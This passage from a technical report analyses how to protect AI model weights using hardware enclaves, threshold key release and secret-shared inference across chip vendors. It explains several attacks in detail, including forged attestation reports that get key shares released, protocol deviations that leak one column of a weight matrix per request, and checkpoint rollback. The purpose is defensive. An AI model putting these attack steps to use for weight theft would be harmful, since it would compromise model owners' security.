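Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the flaw in existing chips. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that its enclaves are not designed to resist such physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption. AMD also considers the attacks out of scope. Nertney and Mandakolathur name protection against interposers on memory buses as a goal of NVIDIA's confidential computing, but they leave the encryption of host memory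 to the processor makers, who consider interposer attacks out of scope.

An attacker does not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors, in which researchers obtained the attestation seed by running their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD's patch blocks this attack, but it cannot make an already extracted seed secret again.

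### Why honest share holders can hand the key to a forger

A stolen attestation key is more dangerous to threshold key release than a break-in at a single replica. Suppose the three share holders run on Intel, AMD and Amazon Nitro hardware, and the owner serves its model on Intel machines with NVIDIA GPUs. A thief with an Intel attestation key can forge a report that contains the approved measurement and the thief's own public key. All three holders trace the valid signature to Intel's root key and encrypt their shares for the thief.

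All the holders are working correctly, and no one has broken into any of them. Using different chips protects only the shares that the holders store. Raising the threshold to 3 out of 3 does not help, because all three holders accept the same forgery. Allowing inference on AMD machines as well would weaken the system, since a forger could then choose whichever vendor was easier to break.

The thief can use any server of an accepted type, including one bought second-hand and taken apart, without touching the owner's machines. The thief also needs the encrypted weight files and the wrapped data key, but both designs assume that an attacker can copy everything in the operator's storage.

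The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and received its consensus seed, the secret that the network gives to trusted machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had an admission control beyond attestation or added one.

### Stricter checks at admission

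Someone who can forge a CPU report can also get past a check that requires GPU evidence, without breaking the GPU's protections. TEE.fail shows that the forger can borrow an attestation from a genuine GPU. Intel and NVIDIA offer a service that verifies CPU and GPU evidence together, but a genuine GPU report establishes only that a protected GPU exists somewhere. The approved program in the virtual machine is supposed to make sure that this GPU is attached to the machine, and someone who has forged the CPU report is not running that program. The forger therefore needs only temporary access to a real GPU to pass the extra check.

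GPU evidence would protect the weights better if the GPU itself received the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the CPU passes along ciphertext it cannot read. An attacker who forged an Intel report would then also need an NVIDIA key to get the weights. But this requires an accelerator that can request keys and decrypt model files by itself. In the systems NVIDIA sells, the virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the GPU.

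Registering known machines is more effective. The vendor's certificate ties each attestation key to one machine, so the share holders can keep a list of the owner's approved machines and refuse all others. A key extracted from the thief's own machine then fails, and the thief has to attack a machine on the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list, along with proof that a machine is in a secure location.

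Ordinary attestation does not prove where a machine is, so someone has to vouch for its location. The Ritual engineer's essay points out that anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce an Intel TDX report indistinguishable from one made in a Google data centre. Microsoft and Amazon do sign a statement that a machine is theirs. Intel has designed a similar signature that any hosting company could use, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, but had not released the tools for it when the essay appeared. AMD had not announced an equivalent by then. Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain companies, sends people to verify machines one at a time, which would be slow for a large fleet but is feasible for an owner with a few hundred servers.

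How much registration helps depends on who has physical control of the listed machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* observes that a cloud company usually both runs the hypervisor, which the enclave design does not trust, and guards the building, which the design trusts it to do. Relying on whoever guards the building may be reasonable in a well-guarded cloud data centre, where an employee would have to carry an interposer past guards and cameras and fit it to a running server unnoticed. It makes little sense when the suspected thief is a customer running the model in its own building. Registration is also weak against software attacks like the one on Milan, which an administrator could carry out on a listed machine without opening it.

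Governments are a separate worry. The same essay suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep the secrets behind each chip's keys, and that a court or agency could order them to hand them over. The essay calls this speculative, but if it is right, a state could forge a report in the name of a registered machine without physical access to it.

The owner can also limit how often the holders release the key. If it plans to start five replicas in a given hour, it can allow five releases in that hour and none at other times. A forger then has to use up a release that a real machine needs, and the owner learns of the theft when that machine fails to start. By then it is too late to save the weights, because one release is enough to decrypt the entire model. Strict limits are also hard to keep in a large service, because machines crash and restart at unpredictable times, and an operator can cause a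 crash to get an extra release.

### Slowing a theft at run time

Admission checks don't stop a thief who gets into an enclave after it has received the key. Limiting outgoing traffic still helps at that stage, because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1 TB, which a thief could copy in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A service that generates 100,000 tokens per second, at 4 bytes per token, sends only about 400 kilobytes per second. The owner could therefore cap outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second without slowing the service, and the same theft would take more than 11 days even if the thief used the whole allowance.

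The cap has to apply to all replicas together. Otherwise a thief who exploits the same bug in ten of them can take a tenth of the model from each and finish in little more than a day. Equipment that the thief does not control also has to enforce the cap. The inference enclave cannot do this reliably, since an attacker who controls its software can switch the cap off. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for virtual machines, the operator runs the network and the customer decides which outgoing connections to allow. The cap can therefore slow an outside hacker when the operator and customer are both honest, but it does not stop an operator from recording the traffic or removing the cap.

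Threshold key release has a further weakness, because the encrypted weight files are in ordinary storage and the thief may already have copied them. Then only the 32-byte data key has to leave the enclave, and it is small enough to pass under any traffic cap unnoticed. This is another reason to erase the data key right after loading, and the owner should also limit traffic out of the storage system. A cap on the inference enclave's traffic doesn't help against forged evidence either, because the forger receives the key shares from the holders and decrypts the files elsewhere.

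Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make stolen memory harder to use. It scatters the weights across GPU memory in a shuffled order and restricts spare capacity on the link between CPU and GPU, with little slowdown. A thief who copies the raw memory gets fragments without the map that puts them in order. The researchers say they aim to make theft harder rather than guarantee secrecy. They exclude attackers who can read the map or change the inference program, and a thief who has broken into the inference enclave can do both.

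## How can enclaves run a language model on shares of its weights?

In secret-shared inference, the compute enclaves must do every calculation in the model on shares. Addition is easy, but multiplication takes one exchange of messages, and functions such as softmax take either many exchanges or a lot of preparation.

Most large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar layers. Inside the model, a token is a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations. A typical layer works as follows:

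- Normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale.
- Three weight matrices turn the vector into a query, a key and a value.
- Attention scores the query against the key of every token so far, converts the scores into proportions with the softmax function, and mixes the values in those proportions.
- Another weight matrix transforms the mixture, and the layer adds the result to the original vector.
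- After a second normalisation, one weight matrix widens the vector, an activation function changes each number separately, and a last matrix narrows the vector again. The layer adds this result too.

The activations have to stay secret, even if the owner doesn't mind the operator reading the prompts, because they can reveal the weights. A weight matrix W turns a vector x into Wx. If x has 8,192 entries, a thief who saw 8,192 linearly independent inputs and their outputs could work out W by solving linear equations. The enclaves therefore keep the activations as shares throughout the model.

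### Fractions as whole numbers

Models calculate with fractions, but secret sharing needs whole numbers that wrap around, in a number system called a ring. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents a system from Ant Group that runs language models on three servers. The system calculates modulo 2⁶⁴ and uses the last 18 of the 64 bits for the fraction. To store a number, it multiplies by 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and rounds, so 0.75 becomes 196,608. Negative numbers take the upper half of the range, so −0.75 becomes 2⁶⁴ − 196,608. This format can represent numbers up to about 35 trillion in either direction, in steps of about 0.000004.

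An example in a smaller ring, the integers modulo 256, is easier to follow by hand. With two fractional bits, each number is multiplied by 4 before storage, so the weight 1.75 becomes 7 and the activation 1.25 becomes 5.

The model owner converts all the weights in this way and deals additive shares of them to the enclaves once, before the service starts. The enclaves reuse these shares for every token and every user. Each share takes 8 bytes, even if the original weight took only one, so each enclave needs 8 TB for a model with a trillion weights.

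Suppose enclave A holds 100 and enclave B holds 163 as their shares of the 7. The shares add up to 263, which is 7 modulo 256. Their shares of the 5 are 50 and 211. To add the two numbers, A computes 100 + 50 = 150 and B computes 163 + 211 = 374, which is 118 modulo 256. The results are shares of 12, and the enclaves computed them without exchanging anything. They can also multiply by a number that everyone knows without communicating, because each enclave can multiply its own share.

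### Multiplying two secret numbers

Multiplying the 7 by the 5 is harder. The product (100 + 163) × (50 + 211) contains the terms 100 × 211 and 163 × 50, which each combine a number from A with one from B. Neither enclave can compute these terms without the other's share.

A Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver, solves this problem. It consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all prepared in advance and handed out as shares. Here a = 20, b = 9 and c = 180.

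| Number | Share of enclave A | Share of enclave B |
|---|---|---|
| w = 7 (weight) | 100 | 163 |
| x = 5 (activation) | 50 | 211 |
| a = 20 | 30 | 246 |
| b = 9 | 200 | 65 |
| c = 180 | 90 | 90 |

Each enclave subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. The enclaves then send each other these results and add them up, which reveals two differences:

d = w − a = −13 and e = x − b = −4.

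Since w = a + d and x = b + e, the product is

wx = c + db + ea + de = 180 − 117 − 80 + 52 = 35.

Both enclaves have d and e, so each can compute its part from its own shares of a, b and c. Only A adds the 52. Enclave A gets 238 and B gets 53, which sum to 291, or 35 modulo 256.

Revealing −13 discloses nothing about the weight, because the random mask a hides it as a random share would. This holds only if the enclaves never reuse the mask for another number. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, point out that reusing a mask reveals the difference between the two numbers it hides. If the next activation were 8 and the enclaves masked it with the same 9, they would reveal −1 after −4, and anyone could see that the activation had risen by 3.

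The triples are the correlated randomness of this protocol, and either a dealer or the compute enclaves together can make them. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), whose *Loricae* combines MPC with enclaves, explain that the joint method relies on homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver picks one of several messages without the sender learning which. Using a dealer is faster, but the dealer is sensitive because it knows a. If it also learned d from one of the compute enclaves, it could add the two and get the weight.

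### From single numbers to weight matrices

The same method works for whole matrices. *PermLLM* (2024), a system for private inference over slow networks, uses triples whose factors have the same shapes as the matrices it multiplies. For a weight matrix W and an activation vector x, the triple is a random matrix A, a random vector b and their product c = Ab.

The naive approach, masking the weight matrix W afresh for every token, would take a lot of traffic. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has about 67 million entries, or 537 MB at 8 bytes each, and each enclave would have to send that much per matrix per token. The masked activations have only 8,192 entries, or 66 KB.

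But the weights do not change from one token to the next, so their mask does not have to change either. *CryptGNN* (2025), a system for neural networks that work on graphs, keeps the weight matrix's mask fixed, reveals the masked weights once, and reuses them for later requests from the same client. Compute enclaves for a language model can do the same when they start. They reveal D = W − A once and keep it. For each token they take a fresh vector b with its product c = Ab, reveal e = x − b, and use

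Wx = Dx + Ae + c.

Everyone knows D and e, so each enclave applies D to its share of x, applies its share of A to e, and adds its share of c. With the small numbers, the enclaves' results add up to −65 − 80 + 180 = 35, as before. Reusing a mask for two different numbers is unsafe, but A can stay fixed because it always hides the same W. The enclaves learn D once and learn nothing more about the weights later.

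After the first opening, the traffic for multiplying by weights depends on the number of activations rather than the number of weights. The query, key and value matrices all take the same input, so they can share one masked vector. But each enclave does two matrix multiplications where ordinary inference needs one, and someone still has to prepare a new Ab for every token and every matrix. If the owner updates the weights, it has to deal new shares, and the enclaves need a new mask.

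### Three enclaves with overlapping shares

PUMA avoids Beaver triples by using replicated secret sharing. The owner splits each weight into three random pieces that add up to it and gives every enclave two of them. Enclave A holds the first and second pieces, B the second and third, and C the third and first.

Suppose the pieces of the 7 are 100, 60 and 103, and those of the 5 are 50, 80 and 131. The full product has nine terms, and for each one there is an enclave that holds both of its factors. The enclaves divide the terms among themselves:

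- A: 100 × 50 + 60 × 50 + 100 × 80 = 16,000, or 128 modulo 256
- B: 60 × 80 + 103 × 80 + 60 × 131 = 20,900, or 164
- C: 103 × 131 + 100 × 131 + 103 × 50 = 31,743, or 255

These add up to 547, which is 35 modulo 256. Each enclave now has one piece of the result but needs two to continue. It adds a random mask to its piece and sends the sum to a neighbour. The three masks add up to zero, and the enclaves generate them from keys they agreed on at setup, so they don't need a dealer.

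For a matrix, each enclave adds up the terms for each output value and sends the sum as one ring element, here 8 bytes, however many weights went into it. With the Beaver method and a fixed mask, each enclave instead sends one element for each input value. Both methods send the same total over a layer's two feed-forward matrices, because the first matrix widens the vector by as much as the second narrows it.

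Replicated sharing needs more memory than additive sharing and tolerates fewer break-ins. Each enclave stores two pieces of every weight, or 16 TB for a trillion weights. Any two enclaves together hold all three pieces, so a thief who breaks two of the three vendors' enclaves gets the model. Additive sharing among three enclaves would still protect the weights in that case. Li and colleagues explain that protocols built on additive sharing can keep data secret when all parties but one are corrupt, but they rely on correlated randomness such as Beaver triples. An owner who expects at most one vendor to fail at a time may reasonably prefer the replicated scheme.

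### Rounding after a multiplication

In the example, 7 stands for 1.75 and 5 for 1.25, and the product of those two values is 2.1875. Both factors were multiplied by 4 for storage, so the enclaves' result, 35, is 16 times the true product. To return to the usual format, they have to divide by 4 and drop the remainder, a step called truncation. This gives 8, which stands for 2. PUMA has to do the same with 18 bits, so its rounding error is smaller. Without truncation, its fraction would take up 36 bits after one multiplication and 54 after two, and a third would overflow the 64 bits.

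The enclaves cannot each divide their own share by 4. Enclave A would turn its 238 into 59 and B its 53 into 13, for a total of 72 instead of 8. The original shares add up to 291, so the wrap-around removes 256, but the divided shares add up to only 72, so nothing is removed. The result is therefore too large by a quarter of 256, which is 64. To correct it, the enclaves have to find out whether the sum of their original shares wrapped around, without revealing the shares. This amounts to comparing secret numbers.

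The enclaves can add up all the products that make up an output value before truncating, so they truncate once per output value rather than once per weight. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), which applies these methods to medical chemistry, notes that a smaller ring could halve the traffic but needs more careful truncation. A smaller ring also leaves less room before numbers overflow.

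### Why softmax, activation functions and normalisation are hard

Matrix multiplication is most of the work in ordinary inference. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and report that with cryptography, the other functions account for most of the overhead. Those functions take several exchanges, while multiplying matrices takes only one.

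| Part of the layer | What the enclaves compute on shares | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matrices | Fixed matrix times new vector | One, plus truncation |
| Attention scores and mixing | Products of two sets of activations | One each, plus truncation |
| Adding results to the vector | Sums | None |
| Normalisation | Squares and a reciprocal square root | Several |
| Softmax | Comparisons, exponentials and a reciprocal | Many |
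| Activation function | Comparisons and polynomials | Several |

Enclaves can add and multiply using shares directly, so they can also compute polynomials. Comparisons are much harder. Whether a number is negative depends on its top bit, which depends on the carries from adding the shares. An enclave can't tell from 238 or 53 alone whether their sum is positive. In the older protocols, the enclaves convert the shares into shares of individual bits and work through the carries over several rounds.

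PUMA computes the GELU activation function using comparisons and polynomials. GELU is close to 0 for inputs below −4 and close to the input itself above 3, so PUMA uses 0 and the input in those ranges. It uses a cubic polynomial between −4 and −1.95, and a polynomial of degree 6 between −1.95 and 3. The largest error is about 0.014, and half the errors are below 0.00005. The servers compare the secret input with −4, −1.95 and 3 and keep the results as secret-shared bits. They evaluate both polynomials every time and multiply each value by a bit that is 1 if the input is in that polynomial's range and 0 otherwise. Evaluating only the polynomial that applies would be faster, but would reveal which range the input is in.

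Softmax combines several difficult operations. The servers first find the largest score by comparing scores in pairs, then comparing the larger scores in pairs, and so on. They subtract it from every score, so no score is above zero and the exponentials cannot overflow. PUMA approximates the exponential of x by (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings. For x = −1 this gives 0.362 (the exact value is 0.368). When x is below −14, the exponential is too small for 18 bits, so PUMA uses one more comparison to replace it with 0.

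To turn the exponentials into proportions, the servers must divide each one by the sum of all of them. PUMA computes the reciprocal of the sum once and multiplies every exponential by it, instead of dividing each one separately. The servers can also reduce the reciprocal to multiplications with Newton's method, which improves a guess y for 1/s by replacing it with y(2 − sy). For s = 4, the guess 0.2 becomes 0.24 and then 0.2496, close to the correct 0.25.

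Normalisation starts with the average of the vector, which each server can compute on its own shares. The servers then square the deviations from the average, add them up, and multiply each deviation by the reciprocal square root of the total. PUMA computes this reciprocal square root in one procedure because taking a square root and then dividing would be slower.

Some earlier systems replaced these functions with simpler ones and retrained the model. Without retraining, such a replacement can reduce a model's performance to chance level. When Dong and colleagues put a different kind of normalisation into BERT-Base, a small language model, its score on a test of grammatical judgement fell from 0.616 to −0.020, where 0 is chance level. With PUMA's own approximations, the same model scored 0.613. Across three models and three tasks, PUMA's scores differed from those of ordinary inference by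 at most 0.011. PUMA also produced the same tokens as ordinary inference in an example with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

### Function secret sharing

Newer systems reduce the number of exchanges by sharing functions as well as numbers. In function secret sharing, a dealer turns a function f into two keys. Each of two enclaves evaluates its own key on the same public input, and the two results add up to the value of f. Neither key alone reveals f, beyond general facts such as the size of its input.

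The activations are not public, so the enclaves mask them first. Suppose they want to compute g(x) for a secret x. The dealer picks a random mask r and gives each enclave a share of r and a key for the function that maps c to g(c − r). In a single exchange, the enclaves reveal c = x + r to each other, which reveals nothing about x. Each enclave then evaluates its key at c without further communication. Since c − r = x, the results are shares of g(x).

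Xue and colleagues describe how the keys work for the simplest case, a point function, which has a chosen value at one target input and 0 everywhere else:

1. Each key contains a random seed at the top of a binary tree with one level for every bit of the input.
2. An enclave follows the bits of c down the tree and at each level expands its seed into two new ones, one for each branch.
3. Both keys contain the same correction for each level. If c differs from the target, the corrections make the enclaves' seeds identical from the first differing bit onwards, and the two outputs then cancel to 0.
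4. If c is the target, the seeds stay different to the end, and a last correction makes the outputs add up to the chosen value.

An enclave cannot determine whether c was the target, because it has only its own seeds, which look random in either case. Comparison functions, which have one value below a threshold and 0 above it, use similar trees. With 128-bit seeds, a point-function key for a 64-bit input takes about a kilobyte. Each key works only once, and every activation needs new ones, so even a small model uses gigabytes of keys per query.

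### How FuseFSS evaluates a function

Function secret sharing used to require a separate protocol for each function in the model. *SIGMA* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) built a fast two-party system this way. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replaced SIGMA's hand-written protocols with a compiler, which takes a function described as a list of input ranges with a polynomial for each, and always produces the same kind of protocol. In this protocol, the enclaves reveal the masked input and then perform two local evaluations. A packed comparison returns shares of all the yes-or-no answers the function needs, and an interval lookup returns shares of the coefficients of the polynomial for the input's range.

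The ReLU function, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Modulo 256, the values from 0 to 127 represent zero and the positive numbers, and those from 128 to 255 represent negative numbers. ReLU can therefore be written as px + q, where q is always 0 and p is 1 in the lower range and 0 in the upper range.

Suppose the input is 5 and the mask is 200, so the enclaves reveal 205. The dealer has shifted the ranges by the same 200, so the lower range now covers 200 to 255 and, after wrapping around, 0 to 71, while the upper range covers 72 to 199. Since 205 is in the shifted lower range, the lookup returns shares of p = 1 and q = 0. Neither enclave learns which range matched, because the keys hide the boundaries. The enclaves then multiply p by x with a Beaver triple and obtain shares of 5. If the input were −3, stored as 253, they would reveal 197, which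 is in the shifted upper range, and the result would be 0.

The packed comparison works on the same masked number. To test whether x is below 128, the enclaves need three bits:

- whether the masked number is below 72, the shifted threshold
- whether it is below 200, the mask
- whether shifting the threshold by the mask caused a wrap-around, which it did here

The answer is yes if an odd number of these bits are 1. For 205 they are 0, 0 and 1, so x is below 128. For 197 they are 0, 1 and 1, so x is not below 128. All three bits stay secret-shared. The last bit depends only on the mask, but revealing it would narrow down the mask, and therefore x once the masked number is public.

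Even the size of a key can reveal information about the mask. A mask of 200 splits the lower range in two, making three ranges in total, whereas a mask of 0 or 128 leaves two. FuseFSS therefore pads every lookup to the larger number of ranges. In a test, padding both lookups and comparisons made one GELU evaluation almost four times slower.

Comparisons on masked numbers also solve the truncation problem. Suppose the enclaves have to divide the 35 by 4 and the mask is 230, so they reveal 9. Dividing the masked number and the mask separately by 4 and rounding down gives 2 and 57. The enclaves subtract 1 because 9 leaves a smaller remainder than 230. They add 64 because the masked number is smaller than the mask, which shows that it wrapped around. The result is 2 − 57 − 1 + 64 = 8, which is 35 / 4 rounded down.

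Ma and colleagues compared FuseFSS with ordinary floating-point inference in PyTorch on 13 combinations of model and task. FuseFSS scored higher on eight, the same on two and lower on three. The largest loss was 0.25 percentage points and the largest gain was 0.59, so the differences look like rounding noise rather than damage to the model.

| Model | Task | Floating point (%) | FuseFSS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
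| BERT-tiny | Recognising paraphrases | 76.37 | 76.96 |
| BERT-base | Recognising paraphrases | 88.73 | 88.48 |
| BERT-large | Recognising paraphrases | 87.74 | 87.50 |
| GPT-2 | Predicting the last word of a passage | 60.59 | 60.90 |
| GPT-Neo | Predicting the last word of a passage | 75.46 | 75.57 |

These tests used small, old models on tasks with short answers. The researchers also ran LLaMA models with 7 and 8 billion weights, but reported only their speed, not their accuracy. When a model writes thousands of tokens, it feeds each one back into itself, so a rounding difference that changes one token can change everything after it. The published tests do not show whether such changes make the answer worse.

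FuseFSS does not cover operations on a whole vector, such as finding the largest score for softmax, sorting, or choosing where to send a token. These still need comparison trees or other multi-party protocols. Choosing where to send a token matters for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks and a router picks a few of them for each token. Das and colleagues list a private-inference system for one such model, which has 16.4 billion weights but uses only about 2.8 billion per token. The enclaves cannot simply skip the unused blocks if they keep the router's choice secret. Revealing the choice lets them skip those blocks, but they then learn something about the prompt and the router's weights.

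### Which protocols hide the weights from every server?

Much of the research on private inference aims to protect prompts, and its protocols often assume that some server may know the weights. Das and colleagues count 49 of 62 systems as protecting both the input and the model, but many of those protect the model only from the client.

*Cachemir* (2026) runs language models on encrypted prompts. One server holds the model in plaintext, and the protocol hides the weights from the client and the prompt from the server. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) also describes two-party schemes in which the client learns only the results and the server learns nothing about the prompt. These protocols do little to prevent weight theft from the operator's machines, because a thief who breaks into the server gets the whole model, as would a thief who breaks into an inference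 enclave.

Other protocols assume that the weights are public, which makes them much faster because each server can multiply its share of the activations by a public matrix without sending any messages. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* relies on this and states that with secret weights, every linear layer would need Beaver triples and communication. FuseFSS also treats the weights as public by default. Ma and colleagues note that FuseFSS can be combined with secret-shared weight matrices, since its protocols for the other functions only need shares of the activations as input. Accuracy should then stay about the same, but the model would run more slowly than in their published measurements.

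PUMA hides the weights from every server. The model owner sends shares of the weights to three servers, the client sends them shares of the prompt, and each layer takes shares as input and outputs shares. *SecFormer* (2024) does the same with two servers, each receiving one share of the weights and one of the prompt. An owner who wants to split a model across vendors needs a protocol of this kind, or one designed for public weights with Beaver triples added for multiplying by the weight matrices.

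Secret sharing hides the weights, but according to Das and colleagues, the architecture, matrix dimensions and text length usually remain visible. PUMA and FuseFSS assume semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol even if they try to learn from the data they see. A thief who has taken over an enclave may not follow it.

### Generating text one token at a time

Before the first layer, the enclaves must look up each token's vector in the embedding table, which is part of the weights. If the token is secret, they cannot read its row directly. In PUMA, the client sends the token's number as shares, and the servers test it for equality with every entry in the vocabulary. This produces a shared list with a 1 for the matching entry and 0 for all others, which the servers multiply by the shared table. An owner who only wants to protect the weights can let the enclaves see the token. Each enclave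 then reads the token's row from its own share of the table, without exchanging messages, and the vector stays secret.

To generate text, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which it stores in a key-value cache. *CryptoGen* (2026), a system that combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing, identifies this as the main difference from classification, where the model processes a text only once. A system without a protected cache must reprocess the whole text for each new token, so time and memory grow quadratically. In secret-shared inference, each enclave can keep its shares of the keys and values in its own memory and add new shares after every token.

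The method used for the weights also works for the cache. A token's key does not change once the enclaves have calculated it, so they can reveal it once under a fixed mask and use the masked version for all later queries. For each new token, the enclaves then exchange messages for its own query, key and value, but not for the whole cache. The softmax still takes more work as the text grows, because it needs a comparison and an exponential for every earlier token.

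After the last layer, the enclaves hold shares of the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The simplest next step is to send these shares to the user's device, which adds them up and picks a token. Ma and colleagues mention authorised endpoints where a service deliberately reveals the final logits or predictions. But complete logits leak information about the weights, because they are the product of the last weight matrix and a vector of activations. If the vector has 8,192 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the logits always lie in a small part of the 100,000-dimensional space, and the matrix determines which part. A user who collects enough complete sets of logits can reconstruct the last matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates.

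The owner can prevent this leak by having the enclaves choose the token on shares. Finding the most likely of 100,000 tokens takes 99,999 comparisons, arranged in 17 levels. To sample randomly instead, the enclaves convert the logits into shared probabilities, compute their running totals, and compare each total with a random number that nobody knows. The first total above that number determines the token. Restricting the choice to the most likely candidates, as many services do, requires further comparisons.

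Who learns the chosen token depends on what the owner wants to protect. In PUMA the servers send their shares of the result to the client, and only the client can combine them. The enclaves can also keep the token as shares and feed it into the first layer for the next step, which requires another secret lookup in the embedding table. If prompts and answers need no protection, the enclaves can reveal the token to each other and look up its row directly.

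The enclaves also need a signal to stop generating tokens. After each token, they can reveal a single bit indicating whether it was the end marker, or the client can tell them to stop. Either method reveals the length of the answer to the enclaves and to an operator who counts the messages between them.

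## What do enclaves add to secret-shared inference, and what defeats it?

Li and colleagues open their paper on Loricae with an objection to running secret-shared inference inside enclaves. If enclaves are secure, the owner can run the whole model in one of them and avoid the overhead of computing on shares, and if they are not, putting the shares inside them seems pointless.

MPC protects data from each single party but assumes that the parties do not pool their shares. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, compares this assumption with the trust in a manufacturer that enclaves need. If one operator owns all the servers, it can copy the shares out of ordinary memory and add them up to recover the weights. Enclaves prevent this, and if they come from different vendors, the operator has to break several products instead of one.

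*CoVault* (De Viti, Sheff and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves for this purpose in a system for analysing personal data. The system is meant to run with all parties in one data centre, because a single pair of processor cores running its protocol can fill a connection of several gigabits per second. Enclaves from different vendors keep the parties separate even though they share a building.

MPC also makes up for a weakness of enclaves. An ordinary program may read different memory addresses depending on a secret, and an observer can learn the secret from the pattern of reads. The protocols in CoVault perform the same steps whatever the data, so an observer learns nothing about the data from such patterns.

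### The filmy enclave

Li and colleagues answer the objection with a model they call the filmy enclave, in which an attacker can see all the data a program handles but cannot change the program or its data, or see the cryptographic keys. The enclave must work on shares because the data may leak, but the other parties can rely on it to follow the protocol because the program cannot change.

The threat model lies between two older ones. One assumes that an enclave leaks nothing, and the other assumes that it leaks everything except its attestation keys. Li and colleagues argue that cryptographic libraries get more expert scrutiny than other programs and are better protected against side channels. They add that attestation is partly software, so anyone who trusts it to keep its keys secret should trust similar code to do the same.

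Forcing a party to follow the protocol matters because a small deviation can expose a weight. In the earlier example, the enclaves multiplied a weight of 7 by an activation of 5 and got 35. If enclave B adds 1 to its share of the activation, the activation becomes 6 and the result becomes 42. Anyone who sees both results can subtract 35 from 42 to get the weight.

In a language model, a thief could do this at the last weight matrix, which produces the logits. The thief needs to control one enclave and have a user account that receives complete logits. The thief sends the same prompt repeatedly, raising a different activation each time, and gets one column of the matrix from each altered request. A matrix with 8,192 columns takes 8,192 altered requests and one unaltered request.

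Malicious-secure protocols detect such changes by having the parties check each other's values, but these checks can require far more resources. Li and colleagues cite one protocol whose malicious-secure version uses 16 times the resources of its semi-honest version. Loricae instead runs a semi-honest protocol inside enclaves, where the operator cannot alter the program.

This is not enough by itself, because the operator still supplies some of the enclave's inputs, including the checkpoint, a saved state from which an enclave resumes after a crash. Suppose two enclaves hold the result 35 as the shares 238 and 53, which are added modulo 256, and the operator crashes enclave A before it has saved its share. The enclaves repeat the step with new random numbers and get the shares 100 and 191. The operator then crashes enclave B and restores it from the older checkpoint, which holds the share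 53. The shares now add up to 153 instead of 35, although both are genuine.

Loricae labels every saved value with the session, the enclave and the step of the calculation. It seals the value and label with a key that only the same program on the same processor can derive, so the operator cannot alter them. After every crash, the enclaves agree on a new session, so the labels on values saved during the abandoned attempt no longer match.

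The other input is the stock of Beaver triples, which is often too large for enclave memory. An operator could corrupt a multiplication by giving one enclave its share of the wrong triple. Loricae numbers the triples, and each enclave works out the next number from its place in the calculation, so the enclaves do not have to compare numbers before every multiplication.

Li and colleagues compared Loricae with malicious-secure protocols that do not use enclaves. On a fast local network, Loricae ran small tasks 1.2 times faster on average when most parties were assumed honest, and 71.4 times faster when all but one could be corrupt. On larger tasks, including a neural network, it was 1.2 to 32 times faster. But it was 1.7 times slower on average than the semi-honest protocols on these larger tasks, mainly because of the software that runs programs inside SGX. Over a slow, long-distance connection,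 it was 10.8 times faster on average than the malicious-secure protocols.

### When the attestation key leaks

Loricae assumes the key that signs attestation reports never leaves the enclave. TEE.fail extracted such keys, and an attacker who has one can pass off an altered program as the approved one and deviate from the protocol at will.

The attack therefore breaks integrity as well as secrecy. The argument from similar code also works in reverse, so if the attestation key can leak, the keys that seal the checkpoints and encrypt the messages can too. This leaves a semi-honest protocol with a malicious party, which Loricae was meant to prevent. De Viti and colleagues warn that with a semi-honest protocol, an attacker who actively compromised one of their two enclaves would cause a total loss of security.

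An owner who wants to survive the complete failure of one vendor should therefore use a malicious-secure protocol between the vendors, despite its higher overhead. Enclaves do not remove the need for this protocol, but they still help because an attacker has to break one before it can deviate from the protocol.

Some of Loricae's optional shortcuts are also unsuitable for this owner. One speeds up the joint production of Beaver triples by having one enclave send another a secret number, encrypted under a key the receiver holds. The receiving program is supposed to combine this number with others before decrypting anything, but a thief who has broken the receiving enclave can decrypt it at once and learn the other vendor's part of the masks that hide the weights.

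### What researchers have measured across vendors

TeeDAO, Xu and colleagues' system, uses a malicious-secure protocol. Its committee consists of enclaves on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. Each member holds Shamir shares of the stored secrets. The committee can return a secret to an authorised user, or compute on it without rebuilding it.

The members also decide together who belongs to the committee. When a vendor publishes a list of vulnerable versions, the members check one another's attestation reports against it and vote to remove those affected. The remaining members then refresh the shares. Once patched, a removed enclave can attest again, rejoin and receive a new share.

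Xu and colleagues tested two mixed committees, one of four machines (one SGX, one CSV and two TDX) and one of seven (two SGX, two CSV and three TDX). Reading a secret took 5.8 milliseconds with four members and 2.0 with seven, although the larger committee handled half as many reads per second. Writing a secret took 70.4 milliseconds with four members and 79.0 with seven. With 1,000 stored entries, the committee of seven took 2.6 seconds to restore a failed member and 5.5 seconds to change its membership.

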